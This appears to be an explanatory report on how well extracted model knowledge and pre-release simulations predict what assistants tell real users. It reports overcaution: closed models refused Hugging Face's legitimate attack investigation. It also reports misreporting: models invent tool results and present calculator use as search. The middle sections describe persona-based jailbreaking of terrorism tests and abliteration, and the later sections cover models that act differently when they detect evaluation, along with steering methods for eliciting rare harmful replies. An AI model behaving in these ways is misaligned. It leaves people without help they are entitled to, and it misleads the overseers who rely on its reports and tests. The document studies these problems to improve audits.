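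This probably puts people with less education in a subject at a disadvantage, even when the model treats everyone alike. A nurse describing the headache will mention a stiff neck because nurses know it matters, while someone without medical training may mention only irrelevant details, such as the film they were watching. An extraction program is more like the nurse, since it works through the subject topic by topic and there is no harm in it asking irrelevant questions.

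### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A user may need the model to apply a fact instead of reciting it. Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured the gap between these two abilities in early models. They started with 34,000 encyclopedic facts from LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test from 2019, and kept those that a given model could complete correctly, such as which university Barack Obama graduated from. They then used only these facts to build a new task. Given a question about Obama's university, the model had to pick the one document with the right answer from among several hundred others, including the false "Barack Obama earned a degree from Stanford". The researchers trained the model on this task with 60% of its known facts and tested it on the other 40%.

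Each model was tested only on facts it had already completed correctly, so a perfect score was possible in principle. The four smallest models, with about 125 million parameters each, scored between 78% and 82%. BERT, for example, could complete 47% of the original facts and use 78% of those, so it could both state and use 37% of the original set.

Larger models stored more facts but were no better at using the ones they had stored, at least up to 13 billion parameters, the largest size in the study. Scores also fell sharply when the training and the test covered different kinds of fact, such as birthplaces in training and employers in the test.

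The test may explain part of the gap, because picking one document out of hundreds is harder than filling a blank, and some of the "known" facts may have been lucky guesses that the model couldn't repeat. The models were also not chat models, and all were far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The study is best read as an early demonstration that a model can complete more facts than it can use. Calderon and colleagues found a related problem in much stronger models, which encoded many facts they couldn't reliably state.

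In the Oxford trial, models working alone with the full scenario named a relevant condition in 95% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56%. Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions and the worst at deciding what to do. The doctors' choice between, say, urgent care and an ambulance is partly a matter of judgement, so the models' lower score on this task isn't purely a failure to apply facts. But a patient needs to know whether to call an ambulance, and an audit that collected only facts about each illness would have ranked Llama 3 first.

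### Disagreement and long conversations

Models sometimes withdraw a correct answer when a user objects, even if the objection contains no new information. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. An extraction program does not raise such objections. Suppose an assistant gives the lithium warning in 90% of its first replies, 40% of the users who receive it object that they have taken ibuprofen for years, and the assistant withdraws the warning in 30% of those cases. Then 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.3), or about 79%, of users leave with the warning, but an audit that recorded only first replies would report 90%.

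These figures are invented. Training a model never to back down would be a bad solution, because users are sometimes right. Some participants in the Oxford trial noticed that the model had made a mistake and steered the conversation back. A good assistant would change its answer in response to a sound objection, but not just because a user expressed doubt. To test for this, an auditor has to object to both correct and wrong answers.

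Long conversations create a related difficulty because a model generates each reply from everything said so far, including irrelevant details and its own earlier mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the model's first suggestions were right, but it added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. Two cases in 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 22%, so they are evidence that the problem occurs but hardly any evidence of how often.

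Further messages can also help, as when participants added symptoms they had left out at first. But many extraction prompts start a fresh conversation on one subject, so their results may not hold for a user's twentieth message after a discussion of holiday plans.

### The product around the model

People use the model through a product, and the company can change the answers they see without changing the model's weights. It can do this with a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A model told to keep its replies to two sentences will mention fewer drug interactions than it did in an audit that asked for 50 facts.

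Many services also save money by routing questions that look easy to a smaller model. In BeQu, GPT-5.4 stated 26.4% of the reference facts and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano stated 8.9%. If a service sent 70% of such questions to the smaller model, its answers would state about 14% of the facts on average. An accurate audit of the larger model would therefore overstate how much the service tells its users.

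Retrieval, in which the product looks up documents and gives them to the model, can supply facts that the weights lack, but it doesn't guarantee that users receive them. Command R+ was the only model in the Oxford trial that searched the internet, and it mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than the others. Yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions, an average of between 0.34 and 0.43 each, compared with 0.55 to 0.67 in the control group. The models differed in other ways too, so the trial doesn't measure the effect of retrieval itself.

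Filters and refusal training withhold knowledge the model could state, sometimes from people with a good reason to ask. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face staff wanted help investigating the attack. The company's Yacine Jernite explains in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* that advanced closed models refused because they treated the investigation as an attack. Hugging Face used Chinese open models instead. The closed models may well have had the relevant knowledge, and an audit with the filters switched off would then have listed it, but the investigators couldn't get it.

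### Who the user claims to be

Whether a model answers can depend on what users write about themselves. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has tested this twice with requests that could help someone plan an attack. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the first results, from July. Across 27 models, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when requests were described as research, although their technical content stayed the same.

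About 15% of the replies in that test began with a refusal but then supplied the content. A program that looked only for an opening refusal would have counted these as safe. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that each request was a single question, with no follow-up or second attempt after a refusal. A determined user would keep trying, so the results probably understate what such a person could get.

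The second edition, from October 2026, had 627 requests. Press accounts seem to disagree about how many models failed. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all but two of 134 models gave useful information. CBS News reports that three in five failed, and LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* mentions 162 models.

The accounts are consistent. The organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them. Of those 134, 81 gave a complete answer, 51 gave some useful advice, and two, both from Anthropic, passed provisionally. The 81 are 60% of the ranked models, which matches the three in five that CBS News counts as failures. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall.

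The failure count mainly shows what models can say, because one answer is enough to fail. Suppose a model gave a complete answer to one request in 1,000, at random. Over 627 requests, the chance of at least one complete answer would be about 47%. The chance of failing would be lower, since only answers on mass-casualty subjects count, but a model could refuse nearly everything and still fail. Failing a model for one answer is defensible when the information could do great harm the first time someone gets it. But the count does not show that three in five models usually help terrorists.

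The organisation also reported that the models gave a usable reply in 1.9% of cases when the user claimed to be a terrorist who intended to cause mass harm, and in 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026), a Czech report, explains that these are averages over standard models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they exclude models altered to remove their safeguards.

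The averages hide large differences. LBC reports that 24 models gave at least one complete answer even to the self-declared terrorist. The 1.9% is also an average over many requests, not the chance that any given attempt succeeds. A model may refuse most requests every time and answer a few every time, in which case repeating a refused request would not get an answer.

Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and a model has no way to check. A dishonest user could therefore expect a rate closer to the higher one. The lower rate applies to a user who announces a plan to commit murder, which few real attackers would do. Lowering the rate for everyone would also block people who study terrorism for good reasons. According to The National, the organisation wants hosts to require verified identity for access to models stripped of their safeguards. Verification could also let a service give fuller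 answers to a known laboratory without giving them to everyone who claims to be a researcher.

The test is a limited measure of knowledge because it measures whether a model provides what the user requested, not whether a person could act on it, and a complete answer may still contain mistakes. The organisation also has an interest in the result, since it wants governments to fund independent benchmarks, including its own. The comparison between the two kinds of user is still useful to auditors. They often present themselves as researchers, and this alone could change the list of facts they collect, so they should ask the same questions under several identities and report each set of answers separately.

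The altered models give the clearest evidence that a model can refuse to give information its weights contain. Abliteration finds and cancels the patterns in an open model's weights that lead it to refuse. After abliteration, one of Meta's small models, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 97 to about 3 on the benchmark's 100-point scale. All 13 altered models in the October test failed, and ČT24 gives their average answer rates as 87% to 92%. Abliteration removes refusals but adds no new facts, so most of what the altered models stated must have been in the original weights. A developer who publishes weights should therefore assume that users will eventually get whatever an audit can extract with the refusals removed, even if the original model almost never states it.

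### Does extraction set an upper limit?

Someone who accepts all of this could still argue that extraction sets an upper limit on what a model can tell users from memory. On this argument, users may get less than the auditor did but not more, because the model can't recall what it doesn't hold. A developer could then treat the audit's list as the worst case for dangerous knowledge and the best case for useful knowledge.

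The argument is sound for a perfect audit. Such an audit would list everything that any question could draw from the model's memory, which includes everything users could get from it. Real audits don't produce that list, as the differences between identical Babylon crawls showed. A user who asked about a topic missing from the list could get facts that the audit didn't find.

Users as a group can also explore more of the model than the audit did, even though each of them sees very little. An audit of one subject may involve a few thousand questions, whereas a popular assistant receives millions, in wordings and languages that no auditor thought of. In the opening table, a fact with a 0.01% chance of appearing per attempt had a 1% chance of appearing in the audit, but 100 users got it.

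In the terrorism test, an auditor who used only the self-declared terrorist might have reported 1.9% as the highest rate of usable replies that users could get. That limit would have been wrong, because users with a different one-line description of themselves got usable replies nearly nine times as often. An audit meant to set a limit has to use the most effective questioning that users might attempt, with refusals removed if the weights will be public.

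Even a complete list of single statements would omit the conclusions a model can draw from them. A list of 3,000 statements contains about 4.5 million pairs. Most pairs support no new conclusion, but one statement about how a drug leaves the body and another about what a painkiller does to the kidneys could together imply a warning that isn't on the list. Users also supply facts, such as their symptoms or a document they want explained, and even the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use information about hazardous biology that someone gave them.

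An assistant can also exceed the limit through retrieval. Even if a model has stored nothing about the diabetes of Anna, the woman in the local newspaper, an assistant built on it may find the article and repeat the diagnosis. Adding "from memory" to the claim keeps it true but doesn't protect Anna. If a product has web search, the developer has to test the product as well as the model.

A narrower upper limit still holds despite these objections. It applies to a fixed list of questions written in advance, one version of the model, and answers without retrieval. In the Oxford trial, models given the full scenario named a relevant condition 95% of the time. That rate was a limit of this kind, and conversations with participants never reached it. The limit held for all three models, but it overestimated what participants would report by a factor of nearly three.

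Such a limit is most useful when it is low. Suppose the pharmacists' assistant gives the lithium warning in only 60% of attempts when the question names both drugs, and the auditor has tried a dozen wordings without finding a better one. Users who ask vaguer questions are unlikely to do better. The developer knows before any user trials that a clearer screen layout won't be enough and the assistant needs retraining or a connection to a drug database. If the assistant gives the warning in 99% of attempts, the developer knows only that the weights are not the obstacle, and still has to find out what happens when users don't mention lithium.

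## Can the answers users will get be estimated before release?

A developer can make a useful estimate for answers that come up often if it tests the finished product on the kinds of messages users will send. The estimate is much weaker for answers that appear once in thousands of conversations. Extraction produces a list of facts the model can state. To predict how often users will get them, the auditor also needs a sample of realistic conversations, the full product configuration, repeated trials and a measure of reliability.

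An auditor who invents test messages tends to write clear, complete ones, which are easier to answer than those real users send. Records of conversations with an earlier product are a better source, as long as the auditor draws them at random instead of picking the interesting ones.

The product configuration includes the system prompt, the filters, any search tool and the rules for switching between models. For example, when the filter on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 flagged a prompt, evaluators using Anthropic's service for programmers got a refusal unless they had switched on a fallback to an older model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded the fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Two evaluators could therefore test "Claude Fable 5" and get different answers, even though the model's weights were the same.

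### Three ways to count repeated answers

Suppose an assistant gives the right answer to one question about lithium and ibuprofen in 80% of attempts. If *p* is the chance of a right answer and *k* the number of tries, an auditor can report three things:

- Success at least once in *k* tries, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For five tries, this is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.
- Success in all *k* tries, which has a probability of *p*ᵏ. For five tries, this is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%.
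- The worst result of *k*, which is the lowest score among the *k* replies.

If replies can only be right or wrong, the worst of five is right only when all five are right, and the chance of that is again 32.8%. The worst result is more informative when some failures are worse than others. Suppose 15% of the replies leave out the warning and 5% wrongly call the combination safe. The table shows how the results change with the number of tries.

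| Tries | Right at least once | Right every time | Worst reply calls the combination safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% | 22.6% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 10.7% | 40.1% |

Extraction normally tests whether a system answers correctly at least once. But a patient who asks about painkillers several times a year needs a correct answer every time, and the worst reply matters most if one mistake could put someone in hospital.

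The formulas require the success rate for each question, which the auditor can get only by asking that question repeatedly. An average over many questions could hide that some always succeed and others always fail.

Repeating the same conversations improves an estimate less than adding different ones, though. An estimate of 80% from 1,000 different conversations has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If it came from 100 conversations run ten times each, the margin could be as wide as 8 points, because repeats add almost no information when a conversation gives the same result every time.

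### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most thorough published attempt to forecast a model's behaviour from realistic conversations. The researchers took conversations people had already had with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model then labelled the reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the share of replies with each label became the forecast. After the release, the researchers ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates with the forecast.

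The forecasts used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, programmers' own applications and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply to only part of how people use these models.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. The previous model is GPT-5.2.

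| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

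OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The published rates for GPT-5.4 imply about the same median error for someone who simply assumed that it would behave like GPT-5.2, and Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts had no overall advantage over that assumption.

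The simulation is more useful when behaviour changes. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the actual rate better than the previous model's rate did in eight cases. It did better in only three of the nine that changed less. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, so a developer would want both the simulated rate and the previous model's rate. A sharp difference between the two, as with invented tool results, is a good reason to investigate.

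Realistic messages also gave better forecasts than difficult ones. OpenAI's older test used prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Where both methods covered the same behaviour and its rate changed substantially, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the older test in 7.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted that the rate would fall, when it actually tripled. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the observed rates. The largest errors remained, so changes in what users wrote couldn't explain them. The researchers think the main cause was probably their software for generating replies, which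 differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since corrected this, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Only part of the GPT-5.4 forecast was made before release, despite the paper's title. The researchers registered one set of predictions in March 2026, before the model came out, then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April. They had not yet looked at the outcomes, so the second set is still a fair test of the method. But a developer deciding in March would have had only the first set, which showed no significant advantage over the previous rates or the older test.

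### Unwanted behaviour is not the same as a wrong answer

The study measured only unwanted behaviour and did not check whether factual answers were correct. Its nearest category, fabricated facts, covers replies that present information as true when the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't. If a model mistakenly treats lithium and ibuprofen as safe together, its reasoning will contain the same mistake, so the judge won't count the reply. The judge also won't count a reply that omits the warning about combining them. Even on this narrower measure, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5.

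OpenAI's summary describes the technique as suitable for any property of a model's replies. That is plausible, since the replay works the same way whichever property is judged. To grade factual answers, though, the judge would need a list of what a correct reply should contain, and the existing judges don't have one.

### Could the model tell that it was a simulation?

A model that recognises a test may respond differently than it would to a real user. To check for this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as tests or ordinary use. It classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. Many of the real conversations it classified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. For traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, mainly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

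The classifier therefore couldn't distinguish the simulation from real use, at least for ordinary chat. An extraction prompt asking for 50 facts about Vannevar Bush would probably look much more like a test. This is another reason not to treat an extraction result as a forecast, although a model may not state different facts when it detects a test.

Outside auditors rarely have a company's conversation records. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use such a collection to find large problems, but not to choose between two similar models.

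### Answers too rare to sample

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. The chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests is 9.5% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but a million conversations after release would produce it about 100 times. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about a million to estimate its rate to within 20%. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the general rule that *n* samples are enough only if the probability is larger than about 1 in *n*. OpenAI states that its simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

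One way around this is to extrapolate. Some messages are far more likely than others to elicit a given behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this as each message's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour in one attempt. They use the highest probabilities among their test messages to forecast the highest probability among the much larger number of messages sent after release. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

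In a simplified example, an auditor tests 1,000 messages and estimates the probability that each one produces the behaviour. The hundredth-highest probability is 0.01%, the tenth-highest is 0.1% and the highest is 1%, so each tenfold step up the ranking multiplies the probability by ten. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 messages should produce the behaviour about 10% of the time. The auditor can check the pattern by fitting it to 100 of the messages and comparing its forecast with the other 900. That would test the forecast over only a tenfold increase in messages, whereas a popular product might receive a million times as many messages as the audit.

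The forecast also needs a good estimate for each test message, and a probability of 0.01% is hard to measure by sending the message repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model towards the harmful behaviour so that it occurs often, then correct for the steering. Suppose the steered copy gives a harmful reply in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and each of those replies is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The auditor counts each one as a thousandth of a reply, which gives a total of 0.1 in 1,000 attempts, or 1 in 10,000. The auditor also has 100 harmful replies to read, whereas 1,000 attempts with the original model would probably have produced none. But if the steering never brings out one kind of harmful reply, the estimate will be too low, and the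 auditor won't be able to tell from the results.

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) also steers the model, but to find examples rather than to estimate rates. It extends BLOOM, a program that takes a short description of a behaviour, generates 100 scenarios in which it might occur, plays the user for three turns and scores each conversation from 0 to 10. The extension, WILT, revises the program's approach to the conversation based on which earlier attempts scored well, and changes how the tested model picks its words.

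For each word, the program calculates two sets of probabilities from the same model, one under ordinary conditions and one under instructions to show the behaviour. It then combines them as

log *p*(ordinary) + β × log *p*(instructed),

where β sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the model is choosing between "dangerous" and "safe", with ordinary probabilities of 98% and 2%, and instructed ones of 10% and 90%. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so with β = 1 the two words get weights of 0.098 and 0.018. "Safe" now has a chance of about 16% instead of 2%. A word that is almost impossible under ordinary conditions stays unlikely, and a minimum probability rules out the most far-fetched choices.

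Skapars and Manino tested four small open models on eight behaviours, including dangerous medical advice, and WILT scored higher than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm in Qwen3.5-4B, BLOOM averaged 51% of the maximum score and WILT averaged 100% with the same computing time. These percentages measure how strongly the highest-scoring conversation in each scenario showed the behaviour, not how often the model encourages self-harm. With one conversation per scenario, BLOOM averaged 23.5%.

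BLOOM eventually reached the same scores with many more samples, which supports the claim that WILT finds replies the ordinary model can produce. The tested models had only about 3 to 5 billion parameters. The method also requires the model's word probabilities, so an outside auditor can use it on a closed model only with the developer's help.

### Single questions and refusal rates

A simulation can use realistic messages and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises the common habits of testing a model with one prompt at a time and treating its refusal rate as a measure of safety. Its recommendations are based on the company's experience, so the support for these points is mostly argument and example.

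A model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a test that counts refusals. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic considers such a refusal a failure because a person in crisis needs support and directions to human help. It recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. Similarly, an assistant that answers every question about medicines with "ask your doctor" will rarely state anything false, but it won't warn someone taking lithium about ibuprofen.

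Anthropic objects to testing with single prompts because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually, so "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but the conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

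The example shows how a single-prompt test could miss the problem, but not how often it would. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one. That finding is compatible with the example because OpenAI's replays already contained the earlier messages of real conversations, so one new reply could reveal a problem that builds up over time. The replays could not show a user adapting to the new model's answers, as a determined scammer would.

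If one inappropriate reply fails a whole conversation (a worst-of-*k* measure), longer conversations fail more often. When each reply has a 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 6% of three-turn conversations and 18% of ten-turn conversations fail. Auditors should therefore compare models only on conversations of similar length.

Anthropic also warns that a judge model may pass a reply that contains harmful information because it includes a safety warning. In a test of factual answers, the equivalent mistake would be to pass a reply that mentions lithium but still recommends ibuprofen.

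### Turning extracted facts into an answer key

An auditor can simulate conversations with users and check the system's answers against the extracted facts. Combining the two methods helps because simulation doesn't supply the correct answers and extraction doesn't involve users. The following example uses invented figures.

A pharmacy chain is preparing an assistant for its customers. An extraction program collects 3,000 statements about drug interactions from the model, and pharmacists check them against a drug reference. To test the assistant, they choose the 200 correct statements that matter most to customers. They also add important interactions from the reference that the program didn't find, because the test would otherwise omit whatever the model hadn't stated. They put false statements on a separate list of things the assistant must not say.

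For each fact, the pharmacists write down when it applies and what counts as stating it. For the lithium fact, a reply passes if it warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium to a dangerous level or tells the customer not to combine the two drugs without medical advice. General advice to read the leaflet does not pass.

The auditor then draws 100 old chats about pain relief with customers whose prescriptions included lithium. A second model plays each customer, working from a card that lists the symptoms, the medicines, what the customer mentions at once and what they reveal only if asked. The card must not contain the warning, or the simulated customer might steer the conversation towards it. The auditor runs each conversation five times through the finished product, and a judge model compares the replies with the key. Pharmacists check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

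| Conversations | Runs with the warning | Total warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | All five | 150 |
| 20 | Some of the five | 50 |
| 50 | None | 0 |

The warning appears in 200 of 500 runs, so the estimated answer rate in use is 40%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. It appears in at least one run of 50% of the conversations and in every run of 30%. Treating the 500 runs as separate customers would wrongly halve the margin of error.

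During extraction, the model gave the warning in 19 of 20 replies to a direct question, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the missing warnings. The auditor reads the 50 conversations without a warning and finds that in 45 of them, the customer never mentioned lithium and the assistant never asked. The company can tell the assistant to ask about other medicines, then test the change on new conversations.

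According to the separate list, the model called the combination safe in three of the 500 runs, or 0.6%. The 95% interval is about 0.1% to 1.7%, and the true uncertainty is greater if all three came from the same conversation. For 10,000 such customers a year, this gives an estimated 60 dangerous replies, but 12 or 174 would also be compatible with the result. The auditor could steer the model towards this mistake to collect more examples, and use importance sampling for a better estimate.

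For private or hazardous information, the answer key lists only things that should not appear. The pharmacy could use the same conversations to check whether the assistant ever reveals another customer's illness. Finding no such disclosures would put an upper limit on how often they happen, but only for the kinds of conversation in the sample.

### New users, updates and recognised tests

The replayed conversations come from users of an earlier product. If the new assistant is better at explaining test results, people will start sending it test results, and none of the replayed chats will contain them. Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a behaviour typically varied more from week to week within one release than it changed from one release to the next. Some of this weekly variation may come from adjustments that OpenAI made to the product during a release. The researchers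 suggest using the most recent conversations available, which helps with gradual changes but not with sudden ones.

Product updates can make a result obsolete within a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a writer asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" on the Wednesday of its launch week. The question triggered the safety filter, and a weaker model took over. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal response. An auditor should record the date and configuration of every test and rerun a small part of the tests after each update.

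Models' ability to recognize tests may also become a bigger problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that when a simulation has to invent tool outputs, inconsistencies can reveal that the environment is artificial. Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. In one study OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests.

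In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced something it did. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share was 36%. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of how much the models' behaviour changed or in which direction, so an auditor can't correct the rates measured in testing for this effect.

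A simulation also ends with the assistant's reply. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, participants often failed to report a condition that the model had mentioned, and a simulated customer can't reproduce this failure. To find out how many customers put the ibuprofen back on the shelf, the pharmacy would need a trial with real people.

The developer can at least check its estimate after release. It should record the forecast beforehand, then apply the same answer key and judge to a sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did with its 20 behaviours. If the lithium warning reaches 25% of the customers who need it instead of the forecast 40%, replaying some of their conversations through the test setup would show whether the customers or the simulated product differed from what the auditor had assumed.
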